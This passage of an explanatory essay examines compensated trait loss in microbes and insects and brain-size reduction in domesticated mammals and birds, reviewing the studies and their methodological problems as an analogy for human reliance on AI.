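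The enzyme contains a lot of iron, which is scarce in parts of the ocean. A cell without the enzyme needs about 0.2% less iron. If its growth rate rises by the same proportion, the descendants of one such mutant in a global population of 10^25 cells would make up 99% of the population in under 125 years, or about 45,000 generations at one division per day.

The mutant spreads only if the benefit of losing the gene, B, exceeds the cost, C. Suppose that a cell with no protection cannot grow at all, and that growth rises in proportion to protection until it reaches its maximum. Then

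C = (k_M − k) / k_M

where k_M is the protection needed for full growth and k is the protection the mutant actually gets. If B is 0.2%, the neighbours must supply more than 99.8% of the protection needed. At 99.7%, the mutant saves 0.2% and loses 0.3%, so selection removes it. A small saving can therefore pay for the loss of a vital ability, but only if the supply is almost complete.

An experiment with the gut bacterium *E. coli* also shows that this condition can be hard to meet. *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities* followed mutants that could not make an amino acid as they grew among normal cells. The normal cells leaked so little of it that the mutants grew poorly, and the mutants did worse when they clustered together and drained the local supply. They had an advantage only when the researchers added amino acids or when leakage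 passed a threshold.

Whether the loss stops depends on where the supply comes from. If the mutant's own species is the only supplier, each new mutant reduces the supply until losing the gene is no longer an advantage, so some individuals keep the ability. But if unrelated species supply enough and don't compete with the mutant, selection can remove the ability from the whole species. None of the *Prochlorococcus* genomes that Morris and colleagues examined contained the gene.

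### How an optional partnership becomes obligatory

*Emergence of Metabolite Provisioning as a By-Product of Evolved Biological Functions* describes a route from independence to mutual dependence. At first, two microbes can each live alone because they make everything they need, but each also uses substances that leak from the other. Then one loses the gene for making a substance that the other leaks. It grows at least as well as before, but can no longer live alone. If the second microbe later loses an ability that the first makes up for, the two depend on each other.

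In *The Origin of Species*, Darwin proposed a similarly gradual origin for slave-making in ants. Ants might first have collected the pupae of other species as food. Some pupae would have hatched before the ants ate them, and the new workers would have followed their own instincts and done useful work. Selection could then have strengthened the habit of collecting pupae until it produced an ant "abjectly dependent on its slaves".

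Some plants take carbon from fungi but still photosynthesise, and plants that have lost photosynthesis probably evolved from species like these. Losing the fungus is a setback for a plant that uses both sources, but one that no longer photosynthesises will die unless it finds another.

A species that loses its partner can sometimes use a replacement. In one experiment, a second kind of bacterium took over the role of *Buchnera* in pea aphids. But nearly all the species in Ellers and colleagues' survey depend on one particular partner and could die out with it. A species might also regain the lost ability, though this becomes harder as mutations accumulate in the unused genes. A few of the wasp species seemed to have regained the ability to make fat, which suggested that recovery could happen easily, but they are not evidence of recovery if their ancestors never lost the ability.

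### Is this a better comparison for AI than domestication?

Compensated trait loss describes how people might come to depend on AI better than domestication does, because it doesn't require one party to control the other or its breeding. Unlike a farmer with a herd, an AI system that reads scans takes over only one task and doesn't control which radiologists have children. The ants' fungus doesn't control which ants breed either, and the microbes that protect *Prochlorococcus* get no obvious benefit from doing so.

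It also explains why a decline could go unnoticed. A hospital's patients may get the same diagnoses as before, or better ones, while its doctors lose the ability to make them without AI. Counting correct diagnoses would not reveal this loss, just as counting spores would not reveal that the rice fungus needs its bacteria.

Taken literally, though, the concept covers only loss through genetic change. Radiologists who are out of practice, or who never learned to read a scan unaided, are closer to the wasps, whose genes still work. An AI system is also not an organism. Ellers and colleagues have a separate category for losses offset by the nonliving environment. For example, hermit crabs have lost the armour on their abdomens, which empty shells now protect. That category may suit software better, but the effect on selection could be the same.

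The Black Queen hypothesis requires that losing an ability bring a reproductive advantage, and reliance on AI may not meet that condition. *Prochlorococcus* cells without the gene could divide faster, but people who can't do arithmetic because a machine does it for them don't obviously have more children as a result. Without such an advantage, any genetic loss would depend on mutation and drift, which usually work much more slowly than selection. If there were an advantage, AI would be like an unrelated species that supplies what the trait used to provide. The supply wouldn't shrink just because fewer people had the ability, so nothing would guarantee that some people kept it.

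The supply would also have to be dependable for a very long time. Visser and colleagues simulated how wasps' ability to switch on fat production evolves when their hosts are nearly always fat. If the wasps never met lean hosts again, the switch decayed until it worked no better than chance. If they met lean hosts about once every 1,000 generations, the switch eventually worked correctly more than 75% of the time, and at once every 100 generations, more than 90%. Rare interruptions can preserve an inherited ability, but they would not maintain the skill of a surgeon who needs to practise every few months. An AI failure once a decade would be far more frequent than the simulated interruptions, but it would preserve a human ability genetically only if people without that ability had fewer descendants as a result.

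## How much have the brains of domesticated animals shrunk, and can they grow back?

Most domestic animals have smaller brains for their size than their wild relatives, which seems to be a broader loss than an ant losing the ability to make arginine. A similar change in people would be more serious than the loss of a single skill, so it matters how large the reduction is and whether it is permanent.

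### Comparing brains in animals of different sizes

The most direct way to measure brain size is to weigh a fresh brain. But museums mostly keep skulls, so much of the research uses endocranial volume, the volume inside the skull. Researchers calculate it from a CT scan, or from the weight of the beads or lead shot needed to fill the space.

Bigger animals have bigger brains, but not in proportion. A dog that weighs twice as much as another usually has a brain less than twice as heavy, so dividing brain weight by body weight would make every large animal look small-brained. Most researchers instead plot the logarithm of brain size against the logarithm of body size, and fit one line to the wild animals and another to the domestic ones:

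log₁₀ E = a + b log₁₀ M

Here E is brain size, M is body size, b is the slope of the line and a is its height. If the two lines have the same slope, the gap between them gives the difference in relative brain size, which is brain size corrected for body size:

reduction = 1 − 10^(a_domestic − a_wild)

For example, if the line for domestic animals is 0.1 lower on a log10 scale, a domestic animal's brain is about 21% smaller than that of a wild animal of the same size.

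Estimates of how much the brain has shrunk depend on how researchers measure body size. Farm animals often carry extra fat and muscle, which makes their brains look too small for their weight, so some researchers subtract the guts, fur or fat first. Others use skull length, but if breeding has shortened the snout, the brain will look too large for the skull, which hides part of any reduction. *The mammalian brain under domestication* (Balcarcel, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) cites a comparison in which laboratory rats' braincases were 5.9% smaller than those of wild rats relative to skull length, but 16.6% smaller relative to body weight.

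Rabbits are an extreme case. In one study, domestic rabbits weighed nearly four times as much as wild ones. The researchers divided each rabbit's brain volume by the volume expected for its body weight. This ratio was 0.46 for wild rabbits and 0.22 for domestic ones, a fall of 52%. An older study that fitted lines to the data found a reduction of 13%. If expected brain volume rises with the two-thirds power of body weight, as researchers often assume, a rabbit that weighed four times as much but had the same size brain would have a 60% lower ratio.

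### A century of studies

Balcarcel and colleagues reviewed 62 works on the brains of domestic mammals, the earliest from 1912. Of these, 34 measured changes in total brain size. Many were in German and hard to find, and later authors had mostly cited a 1988 summary instead. The table gives the main results, including some new measurements by Balcarcel and colleagues.

| Animal | Relative brain size compared with wild animals | Reason for caution |
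|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 18–41% smaller | The highest figures rely on body weight |
| Dogs | 29% smaller | Breeds in the sample unknown |
| Cattle | 26% smaller | Only 13 wild skulls; muzzle width stood for body size |
| Sheep | 22–24% smaller | Wild sheep were not the ancestor |
| Cats | 18–24% smaller | Wild sample mixed several kinds of wildcat |
| Llamas | 15% smaller | Wild and domestic lines may differ in slope |
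| Goats | 16% smaller | Small samples |
| Horses | 14–16% smaller | Wild horses were not the ancestor |
| Guinea pigs | 12–16% smaller | Ancestral subspecies uncertain |
| Rats | 6–17% smaller | Result depends on the method |
| American mink | 0–20% smaller | Studies disagree |
| Mice | No difference | Mixed ages; size of wild sample unclear |
| Alpacas | 7% smaller to 17% larger | Alpacas have interbred with llamas |

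Total size can also hide differences within the brain. In most of these mammals, the amygdala, which processes fear, has shrunk the most. Domestic birds also usually have smaller brains than wild ones, but *The cerebellar anatomy of red junglefowl and white leghorn chickens* notes that some, such as homing pigeons, have certain brain regions larger than those of wild strains.

### The wrong ancestor

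Many of these studies may have compared domestic animals with the wrong wild ones. Lord, Larson and Karlsson (2020), in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, point out that no living wild population is the ancestor of a domestic one. At best, it is a close relative that has also kept evolving. If wolves' brains had grown since the two lineages separated, for instance, dogs would seem to have lost brain tissue even if their own brains had not changed.

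Some of the animals used for comparison are only distant relatives of the domestic ones. Researchers compared domestic sheep with European wild sheep, whose lineage separated from that of domestic sheep's closest wild relative more than a million years ago. They also compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses. Lord and colleagues cite genetic work suggesting that Przewalski's horses are feral descendants of the first domestic horses. If so, the 14–16% difference in brain size is between two lines of domestic descent. Balcarcel and colleagues instead cite evidence that the two lineages split tens of thousands of years before horses were domesticated, which would still mean that Przewalski's horses are not the ancestors of domestic horses.

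Lord and colleagues also object that most studies use modern breeds, which may have changed through recent breeding rather than domestication. They say that giant dogs have small brains for their skull size, but that average-sized dogs don't differ significantly from modern wolves. Researchers have also rarely worked out how much two populations would differ after the same time apart if neither had been domesticated.

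Balcarcel and colleagues accept that every figure is an approximation, but reply that studies with different methods and species nearly all find that brains shrank, so anyone who disagrees should provide tests that show otherwise. This is a good answer if the problem is random error, because choosing the wrong wild animals for comparison should then have made domestic brains look larger about as often as smaller, and they rarely do. It is a weaker answer to the objection about breeds, because recent breeding could have reduced brain size in many species.

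The choice of ancestor can still change the result for a particular species. Alpacas descend from vicuñas, but researchers once grouped them with llamas and compared both with guanacos, finding a 17.6% reduction in brain size. A reanalysis of brain weights found that alpacas' brains were only 6.8% smaller than vicuñas', and new skull measurements found that alpacas' braincases were 16.5% larger. Alpacas have interbred so much with llamas that neither comparison with vicuñas can isolate the effect of domestication.

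Cats provide a better test. Domestic cats descend from African wildcats, although older studies often compared them with European ones. Lesch, Kitchener and colleagues (2022), in *Cranial volume and palate length of cats*, measured 102 skulls, including those of both wild species. At the same skull length, braincases were about 12 cubic centimetres larger in European wildcats than in domestic cats, but only 2.5 cubic centimetres larger in African wildcats. For a skull 80 millimetres long, their statistical model implies that domestic cats have 30% less braincase volume than European wildcats and 8% less than African ones.

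So the reduction in cats is real but much smaller than the usual figure. Even the 8% estimate is uncertain, because only 19 of the skulls came from African wildcats, and only six of those came from the subspecies that domestic cats descend from.

### Are pigs the most extreme case?

Pigs are reputed to have the largest brain reduction of any domestic animal. In *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation*, Cucchi, Neaux and colleagues (2024) CT-scanned 92 adult skulls from wild boars, domestic pigs and feral pigs (descendants of domestic pigs that live and breed in the wild). Mainland domestic pigs had braincases 18% smaller than those of hunted wild boars, compared with the 30–40% reduction reported in older work.

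The 18% figure is a difference in brain volume, while the older figures are corrected for body size, so they are not quite comparable. Cucchi and colleagues also compared relative brain size, using the width of the opening where the spinal cord enters the skull as a proxy for body size. This opening can be measured even in many damaged or ancient skulls, but its width accounted for only about 15% of the variation in brain volume, so it may be a poor guide to body size in pigs.

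Neither mainland group differed significantly from hunted wild boars in brain volume or relative brain size in pairwise tests. But these groups contained only 14 and 6 pigs, so the tests could easily have missed a real reduction. The type of pig did have a small but significant effect in a test of all the breeds together.

Age could have distorted some earlier comparisons. Cucchi and colleagues scanned a group of wild boars repeatedly and found that their braincases grew by 33% between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Comparing young farm pigs with older boars would therefore exaggerate the effect of domestication unless the comparison accounted for age.

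### When dogs' brains became smaller

Studying ancient skulls can avoid the problem of modern breeds. *Brain size reduction in dogs was already established* (Cucchi, Hays and colleagues, 2026) covers 185 modern and 22 prehistoric wolves and dogs. ScienceAlert's *We now know when dog brains shrank* gives the number of modern specimens as 163, which would make 185 the combined total. The prehistoric skulls are about 5,000 to 35,000 years old.

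Dogs from the end of this period, the Late Neolithic, had brains 46% smaller than wolves'. Some of this difference may reflect smaller bodies, but relative brain size had also fallen, to about the level of modern terriers and toy breeds. The first detectable reduction in dogs' skull size dates to between 9,700 and 8,700 years ago (Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, 2025). Dogs' brains therefore began to shrink long before modern breeding, at least in Western Europe.

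The size of the reduction is less certain because the researchers used skull length to correct for body size. An earlier comparison, which Balcarcel and colleagues review, found that braincase volume rises with skull length at different rates in dogs and wolves, so skull length is an unreliable correction when comparing the two.

The sample also included two much older "protodogs", animals that some researchers consider early dogs. One lived about 35,000 years ago at Goyet in Belgium and the other about 15,000 years ago in France. Neither had a smaller brain for its size than wolves. This might mean that dogs lived with people for thousands of years before their brains shrank, but two skulls are very little evidence, and the Goyet skull may not be a dog's. *3D morphometric analysis of fossil canid skulls* (2015) compared its shape with dog and wolf skulls and concluded that it belonged to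 a wolf.

An experiment with hybrids suggests that the difference in brain size between dogs and wolves is largely genetic. *The Australian dingo*, a review of whether dingoes are wild or feral, describes a study of 45 wolves, 22 dogs and 82 crosses between wolves and poodles. Wolves' brains were 29.8% heavier than poodles'. First-generation hybrids fell in between, with brains about 16% lighter than wolves'. About 30% of second-generation hybrids had brains as heavy as those of one or other of the original parents. We would expect this return to the parents' brain weights if the hybrids had inherited different combinations of wolf and poodle gene variants.

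The dog's brain is not unusual for the dog family, even after a large reduction since the split from wolves. Garamszegi and Kolm (2024), in *The reduction in relative brain size in the domesticated dog*, compared dogs with other members of the family, using data on 25 species. They estimated how brain size varies with body size among the species other than dogs, then used this to predict the brain size of 11 ancient dog breeds. Eight breeds fell within the predicted range. The Akita, the Alaskan malamute and the chow chow had smaller brains than predicted.

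The ancient breeds' brains were on average about 21% smaller than expected for a member of the dog family of their weight. The brain of the common raccoon dog, a wild species, was about 44% smaller than expected. It is the only member of the family that hibernates, and Garamszegi and Kolm suggest that it can't feed a large brain through a long winter, though they looked for an explanation only after seeing the result. Small brains can therefore evolve in the wild too. This is consistent with the comparison with wolves, because a species can lose a good deal of its relative brain size and still fall within the normal range for its family.

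### Mink that returned to the wild

Farmers have bred American mink for their fur since the 1920s. In Europe, many mink escaped and others were deliberately released. Poland has had a feral population since the late 1970s, which has lived for more than 40 generations without farmers to feed it. *Domestication effect of reduced brain size is reverted when mink become feral* (Pohle, Zalewski and colleagues, 2023) compared the skulls of 35 wild mink from the United States with those of 54 farm mink and 203 feral mink from Poland.

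They corrected for body size by dividing braincase volume by the cube of skull length. The table shows the results for males, with every measurement of wild mink set to 1.

| Male mink | Skull length | Skull length cubed | Braincase volume | Volume divided by length cubed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Farm | 1.15 | 1.50 | 1.14 | 0.76 |
| Feral | 1.07 | 1.21 | 1.14 | 0.94 |

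Farm males have braincases 14% larger than those of wild males because breeders made the animals much bigger, but their brains did not grow in proportion. Their skulls are 15% longer, and a skull 15% larger in every direction would have room for 50% more brain. Relative to skull length cubed, their braincases are therefore 24% smaller.

The feral mink regained about three-quarters of their lost relative brain size without growing larger brains, because their skulls became about 7% shorter while braincase volume barely changed. Pohle and colleagues' own percentages, based on the median for each group, are similar. Relative brain size was 23.4% lower in farmed males than in wild males, but only 6.7% lower in feral males. For females, the figures were 29.4% and 8.2%. A leaner diet may also have made some of the feral mink smaller without any genetic change.

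Using the cube of skull length may overcorrect for size. By this measure, wild males have relative braincases about 14% smaller than wild females, a difference that domestication can't explain because both groups are wild. Males are larger, and braincase volume rises more slowly than the cube of skull length. The difference between wild males and females suggests a power of about 1.8 instead of 3. With that power, farm males' braincases are only about 10% smaller than expected, and feral males' are about 2% larger. This check is rough, since the relationship within each sex may be different, but it shows that much of the apparent loss could come from the correction.

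Other mink studies have found different results. The largest that Balcarcel and colleagues review compared 131 farm mink with 248 wild mink and found no difference in relative braincase volume. Another found that feral mink had braincases 14.2% smaller than captive mink of wild stock. The Polish result is therefore good evidence that relative brain size can rise quickly when bodies become smaller, but weaker evidence that farming had first reduced it by a quarter.

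### Other feral animals

Feral pigs in Australia did not regain larger brains. People released domestic pigs there from the late eighteenth century, and Cucchi and colleagues expected some 200 years of finding their own food to have favoured larger brains. But the 18 feral pigs they measured had braincases 14% smaller than those of wild boars, and not significantly different from those of mainland domestic pigs. The researchers suggest that drought and scarce food made a large brain too hard to maintain, but they did not test this explanation. The pigs' mixed European and Asian ancestry also makes it hard to know how large their brains were at first.

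An older study of eight feral pigs from the Galápagos Islands also found no difference from domestic pigs. Feral pigs on Sardinia, however, have regained larger brains, with more densely packed nerve cells in the parts that process smell. They still lack some of the proteins associated with wild boars' keen sense of smell, so Pohle and colleagues call this a partial recovery.

Dingoes descend from domestic dogs and have lived wild in Australia for thousands of years. Pohle and colleagues cite a 2018 study that found dingoes had larger brains than domestic dogs, both in absolute terms and relative to body size, although earlier studies had found otherwise. Even if the newer result is right, it may not show regrowth, because dingoes' ancestors may have left human care before their brains had shrunk as much as those of the dogs in the comparison.

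A 1958 study reported that domestic donkeys had brains about 15% smaller than those of feral donkeys in South America, whose population had been living in the wild for only about 50 years. The study gave no sample sizes, and without wild donkeys for comparison it could not show whether the feral animals had regained any brain size lost during domestication.

These cases don't support a general rule about whether brain size lost in domestication returns. Few studies have compared wild, domestic and feral animals of the same species, and a feral population may face harder conditions than its wild ancestors did.

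### Captivity alone

If a protected life were enough to shrink an animal's brain, wild animals raised in captivity should show the effect without any breeding. Cucchi and colleagues tested this with 22 wild boars that were born free and caught at six months old. They raised twelve in a 3,000-square-metre enclosure and ten in a 100-square-metre stall until the boars were about two years old.

The captive boars' median braincase volume was 6% larger than that of hunted boars, although the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected it to be smaller, because the captive boars had no territory to learn and did not need to search for food. The boars' brains also grew no less in the small stall than in the enclosure. Regular, nutritious food may have helped their brains to grow. Captivity in the first six months of life might still have an effect, which the experiment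 could not test because all the boars had spent those months in the wild.

Fat-tailed dunnarts, mouse-sized Australian marsupials that eat insects, have lived in captivity for much longer. Scicluna, Parrott and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impacts of captivity on skull morphology and endocranial volume*, studied a laboratory colony that had bred for tens of generations. The animals ate mostly softened cat food, with live insects three times a week. The researchers again expected smaller brains, but the captive dunnarts' braincases averaged 3.8% larger than those of wild dunnarts, even though their skulls were about 4% shorter.

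Better nutrition may explain this result too, and keepers occasionally added wild animals to the colony, which would have slowed any genetic change. The result also doesn't hold for every species. Pohle and colleagues cite work in which guppies raised in a laboratory had smaller brains relative to body size than wild guppies. But the boars and dunnarts show that an animal can live in a cage, with all its food provided, without its brain shrinking, and for the dunnarts this remained true after many generations.

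## Did an easier life shrink these brains, or did breeding for other traits?

The captive boars and dunnarts kept their brain size while people fed and protected them, so an easy life may not be what shrank the brains of farm animals and pets. Breeding for other traits could have shrunk them instead. Farmers bred from the calmest cows, the fastest-growing pigs and the hens that laid the most eggs, and a smaller brain might have come with any of these traits.

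The comparison with AI depends on whether relaxed or directed selection shrank the brains of domestic animals. In directed selection, someone chooses which animals breed and for what trait, while relaxed selection needs no breeder. If relaxed selection was the cause, people's brains might eventually shrink too as AI provides for them. But we can infer little about people from a cow's small brain if breeders caused it, because nobody chooses which people have children.

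Several explanations could be true at once, but they lead us to expect different things.

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Lower cognitive demand (relaxed selection) | Brains shrink wherever life gets safer and food easier to find, even without a breeder |
| Selection for tameness | Tamer animals have smaller brains than others living in the same conditions, especially in regions that process fear |
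| Neural crest changes | Smaller brains occur together with shorter snouts, white patches and floppy ears |
| Energy trade-offs | Smaller brains occur together with longer guts, more milk or more young |
| Growth of the body | Brains are smaller only in relation to a larger body |

### Lower cognitive demand

Brains use a lot of energy, so selection may favour smaller ones once people supply food and keep predators away. The Jerusalem Post reports that dogs' brains shrank as people settled down and began to farm, and gives this energy saving as a possible reason. But farming also changed what dogs ate, and probably which dogs people kept, so the timing fits other explanations too.

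The energy argument also has a weakness, because saving energy helps most when food is short, and domestic animals often have plenty. A smaller brain would then be an advantage mainly if the animal could put the saved energy into something else, such as producing milk or young.

Many islands have few predators, so their wildlife offers a way to test whether an easier life shrinks brains without selective breeding. In *The influence of domestication, insularity and sociality on the tempo and mode*, Castiglione, Serio and colleagues (2021) compared brain evolution in 426 kinds of mammal, including 72 domestic breeds and 19 species that live only on islands. After allowing for body size, they found that domestic breeds had evolved smaller brains faster than wild species' brains had changed, while island species' brains had evolved no faster than those of mainland species. This counts against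 the idea that safety alone shrinks brains quickly, though 19 species is a small sample and island life can be hard in other ways. Among extinct island mammals, some researchers think a goat and Madagascar's hippos evolved smaller brains, but dwarf elephants seem to have had very large ones for their size.

Modern dogs don't fit the easy-life explanation well either. In *Evolution of relative brain size in dogs*, Garamszegi, Kubinyi and colleagues (2023) studied 159 breeds. The breeds least closely related to wolves, which are mostly the younger ones, had larger brains for their weight than breeds closer to wolves. If an easy life kept shrinking brains, we would expect the opposite. The researchers suggest that living in human families may have favoured social skills, but they call this speculation. They also found no difference in relative brain size between herding, hunting and toy breeds,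 although toy breeds have much less work to do than herding breeds. They still describe domestication as a well-known example of relaxed selection on cognition, but their study did not test that explanation.

### Tameness and the brains of cattle

Selection for tameness doesn't have to be deliberate, because animals that panic around people breed badly in captivity. This is still selection for a trait, so it would not be evidence for relaxed selection.

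In Cattle Range's *Domesticated cows have significantly smaller brains than bullfighting cattle* (2021), Balcarcel says that shrinkage of the region that processes fear and aggression reportedly drives the reduction in brain size in most domestic mammals, as we'd expect if breeding for tameness were the cause. However, *The cerebellar anatomy of red junglefowl and white leghorn chickens* reports that regions for smell, sight, hearing and movement have also shrunk, and that all contribute to the difference in total size. Selection against fear would have to affect much more than the fear circuits to explain this.

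In 2021, Balcarcel and colleagues compared aurochs, the extinct wild ancestors of cattle, with domestic cattle that have different amounts of contact with people. According to Cattle Range, dairy cattle had brains 30.6% smaller than those of aurochs, about twice the reduction in bullfighting cattle. *More interaction with humans means smaller brains for cows* (2021) explains that farmers raise bullfighting cattle away from people to keep them aggressive, but value docility in dairy cows because it makes them easier to milk.

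Balcarcel said that the reductions correlate with both selection for docility and the intensity of human contact, which makes their effects hard to separate. Dairy cows also live more protected lives than bullfighting cattle and produce far more milk, so tameness, relaxed selection and an energy trade-off would all lead us to expect dairy cattle to have the smallest brains. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need something like a docile breed that had fended for itself for centuries, or an aggressive one that had been kept in barns for as long.

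### Junglefowl bred for low fear

Researchers in Sweden used red junglefowl, the wild ancestors of chickens, to separate the effects of selection for tameness from those of an easier life. They crossed birds from two zoo populations, then bred one line from the least fearful birds and another from the most fearful. Both lines had the same housing and unlimited food, so any inherited difference between them must be due to selection or chance.

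Katajamaa and Jensen (2020), in *Selection for reduced fear in red junglefowl changes brain composition*, weighed the brains of 18 five-week-old chicks from each line after ten generations. The low-fear chicks had heavier brains, but their bodies were proportionally heavier still, so the brain made up a smaller percentage of body weight. The difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for how brain weight normally rises with body weight. The percentage was lower because breeding for low fear had produced bigger birds. Even that change in body size might be partly due to chance, since the experiment had only one line of each kind.

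In *Selection for Tameness in Red Junglefowl Recapitulates Genetic Loci*, Guerrero‐Bosagna, Pértille and colleagues (2025) looked for the genes involved. After eight generations of selection, they crossed four birds from each line and bred from the offspring for two more generations, which mixed the two lines' gene variants. Fear and brain size should then stay associated only if the same genes affect both, or if the genes for each lie close together on a chromosome. They scored how each bird reacted to an approaching person, weighed four parts of its brain and compared the birds at 10,621 genetic markers.

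They found 14 regions of the genome linked to fear of humans, though only two met the stricter statistical threshold. In eight places, a region linked to fear lay near a region linked to the size of the brain or part of it. An earlier study that crossed junglefowl with domestic chickens found 20 regions that affect the brain, and 13 of these overlapped with the clusters in the new study. Guerrero‐Bosagna and colleagues conclude that selection for tameness could have started the core changes of domestication.

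The results are good evidence that breeding for tameness can affect the make-up of the brain, but not that it makes brains smaller. The researchers could not tell whether single genes affect both traits or separate genes lie side by side. They found more than 90 links between regions of the genome and traits, so some would lie close together by chance. Birds with smaller brains were not measurably less afraid of people. Only the size of the cerebellum was related to fear, and it accounted for about 3% of the variation in how strongly chicks reacted to flashes of light.

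### The Russian farm foxes

The best-known experiment on tameness began in the Soviet Union at the end of the 1950s, when Dmitry Belyaev took 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms and started breeding the tamest. Within ten generations, he had foxes that sought human attention, and some had floppy ears, curled tails or white patches. Many later accounts say he started with wild foxes and that selection for tameness alone produced all these traits.

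Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced the foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had been breeding foxes since the 1880s. Most wild foxes would not breed in captivity, and females often ate their young, so the animals that founded the farms were already unusual. A 1922 photograph shows Leo Frank, a promoter of the fur industry, holding one of his farm foxes in his arms. Frank sent 65 pairs to Russia in 1928, and mitochondrial DNA from 24 of the experiment's foxes was all of Canadian origin.

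White patches, ears that were slow to stand up and changes in the breeding season had all appeared in foxes on Prince Edward Island before Belyaev began. They were also uncommon in his tame foxes. About 12% had white patches, compared with 1% of unselected foxes, and 0.23% had ears that were slow to stand up, compared with 0.17%. In populations this small, chance alone could produce such differences. A reply, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepts some of these points but argues that Lord and colleagues' criteria are so strict that they exclude traits found in nearly all domestic animals.

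The foxes' behaviour did change quickly, as we'd expect under such strict selection. The expected change in a trait's average per generation is

R = i h² σ

where σ is the trait's standard deviation, h² is its heritability and i is how many standard deviations the parents' average lies above that of the whole population. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* reports that about 5% of males and 20% of females bred in each generation. If these were the tamest, i was about 1.7. With a heritability of 0.3, tameness would rise by about half a standard deviation per generation.

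Breeding for tameness could also shrink the brain by accident. If brain size were as heritable as tameness and had a genetic correlation of just −0.2 with it, brain size would fall by about a tenth of a standard deviation per generation, or one standard deviation in ten generations. The heritability and correlation are only illustrative, but they show that a breeder can unintentionally change a trait far faster than mutation breaks down an unused gene.

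The tame foxes' brains did not shrink, however. Hecht, Kukekova and colleagues (2021), in *Neuromorphological changes following selection for tameness and aggression*, scanned the brains of 30 male foxes from three strains: one bred for tameness, one bred for aggression towards people, and conventional farm foxes. Both the tame and the aggressive foxes had more grey matter than the conventional ones. Many of the same regions were enlarged in both, including the amygdala, which should have been smaller in the tame foxes if breeding out fear shrinks the brain's fear centre.

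In the Harvard Gazette's *New wrinkle in tale of wolf-to-dog evolution* (2021), the researchers suggest that grey matter may at first increase when behaviour evolves fast. Alternatively, the conventional foxes' brains may have become smaller by chance, which would make the other two strains' brains look enlarged. The study did not compare the three strains with wild foxes, so it can't show whether farm life had already shrunk the brains of all three. It does show that breeding for tameness need not shrink the brain, at least over several decades.

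### The neural crest

Neural crest cells migrate through the early embryo and help form pigment cells, the face and the adrenal glands, which release stress hormones. According to the neural crest hypothesis, tame animals have slightly fewer of these cells, or their cells migrate less well. Selection for tameness would then also produce white patches, floppy ears and short snouts.

The neural crest hypothesis explains smaller brains less directly. Lesch, Kotrschal and colleagues (2022), in *The expensive-tissue hypothesis may help explain brain-size reduction during domestication*, note that the neural crest is involved in forebrain and midbrain development, but that nobody has shown that it affects overall brain size. Their measurements of cats also count against the hypothesis, because domestic cats had smaller braincases than wildcats but no shorter snouts.

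The other traits do not reliably occur together either. Lord and colleagues compared ten publications on the domestication syndrome and found no trait that all ten included; seven included smaller brains. They also cite a large study of dogs that did not find the expected association between body traits and behaviour. *The neural crest cell hypothesis* argues that the evidence from genome scans is weaker than it first seems. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* attributes the shared traits to changes in reproduction instead. Even if the neural crest hypothesis is right, it describes how selection for tameness might work, so it does not support relaxed selection.

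### Milk, eggs and longer guts

The expensive-tissue hypothesis began as an explanation of why primates with large brains have small guts. Both organs use a lot of energy, so an animal with a limited supply can't easily support more of both. When researchers selected guppies for larger brains, the fish also evolved shorter guts, which supports this trade-off.

Lesch and colleagues suggest two ways a trade-off between gut and brain could have shrunk cats' brains. Cats that ate people's leftovers may have needed longer guts to digest starch, which left less energy for the brain. Or easy food may have relaxed selection on brain size, and the energy saved then went into the gut. Only the second is relaxed selection, but both would give domestic cats longer guts and smaller brains than wildcats. When Lesch and colleagues wrote, researchers had not yet compared gut length and brain size in the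 two. Finding the expected difference would not show which organ changed first.

Breeding for milk, eggs or large litters could divert energy in the same way. Katajamaa and Jensen cite work in which Japanese quail selected for larger eggs had a smaller cerebellum than quail selected for smaller ones. But Garamszegi and colleagues found no association between litter size and relative brain size among dog breeds. Fertility may therefore affect brain size in hens that lay 300 eggs a year but not in dogs.

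### Bodies that outgrew their brains

White Leghorn chickens have heavier brains than junglefowl, but their brains are smaller relative to their much heavier bodies. When researchers crossed the two, they found that different regions of the genome affected brain size and body weight. The variants for larger brains came from the domestic parent. Guerrero‐Bosagna and colleagues explain that the chickens' large increase in body size had hidden this effect. Domestication had enlarged these brains, though the usual correction for body size makes them look reduced.

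The same thing can happen in dogs. Across breeds, brain volume rises with roughly the 0.27 power of body weight, so doubling the weight makes the brain about 20% larger. Someone who assumed a two-thirds power would expect a 59% increase and conclude that the brain had shrunk by 24%.

Body growth can't explain the whole difference between dogs and wolves, though. Garamszegi and colleagues paired 55 wolves with dog breeds of similar weight and found that the wolves' brains were about 24% larger, so the dogs' were about 20% smaller. This conflicts with Lord and colleagues' claim, based on skull size instead of body weight, that average-sized dogs do not differ significantly from wolves in brain size.

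### How much is due to relaxed selection?

None of these studies divides the reduction in brain size among its possible causes, so we can't say how much of it came from relaxed selection. In chickens, body growth could account for all of the apparent loss. In dogs and cats, some reduction remains after allowing for body size, and relaxed selection might explain most of it or none. Relaxed selection is a plausible cause, but the evidence from island mammals and modern dog breeds gives it little support.

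A direct test would be to protect and feed wild animals for many generations while breeding them at random, then compare their brains with those of the original wild population. The dunnart colony comes closest, and its animals' brains did not shrink. The small brains of domestic animals are therefore not good evidence that protection and food alone can shrink a brain.

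## Are domesticated animals less intelligent than their wild relatives?

An animal with a smaller brain is not necessarily less intelligent, so researchers have also tested domesticated and wild animals on the same problems. Bessa Ferreira, Lansade and colleagues (2023), in *Are domesticated animals dumber than their wild relatives?*, reviewed 88 such studies. Wild animals did better in about 30% of them, domesticated animals in another 30%, and the two did about equally well in the remaining 40%. The reviewers consider the question unresolved. Castro, Nowak and Dufour (2026), in *Smart Ungulates*, still saw no clear evidence that domestication has an overall effect on cognition, but they cite only the 2023 review for that.

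### Counting studies

A count like this weights every study equally, however many animals the researchers tested and however large a difference they found. Suppose that wild animals are better at some task by half a standard deviation, and that each study compares 12 wild animals with 12 domestic ones. Only about one study in five would find a statistically significant difference. Someone who counted the studies would find that a large majority reported no difference, and might wrongly conclude that there was none.

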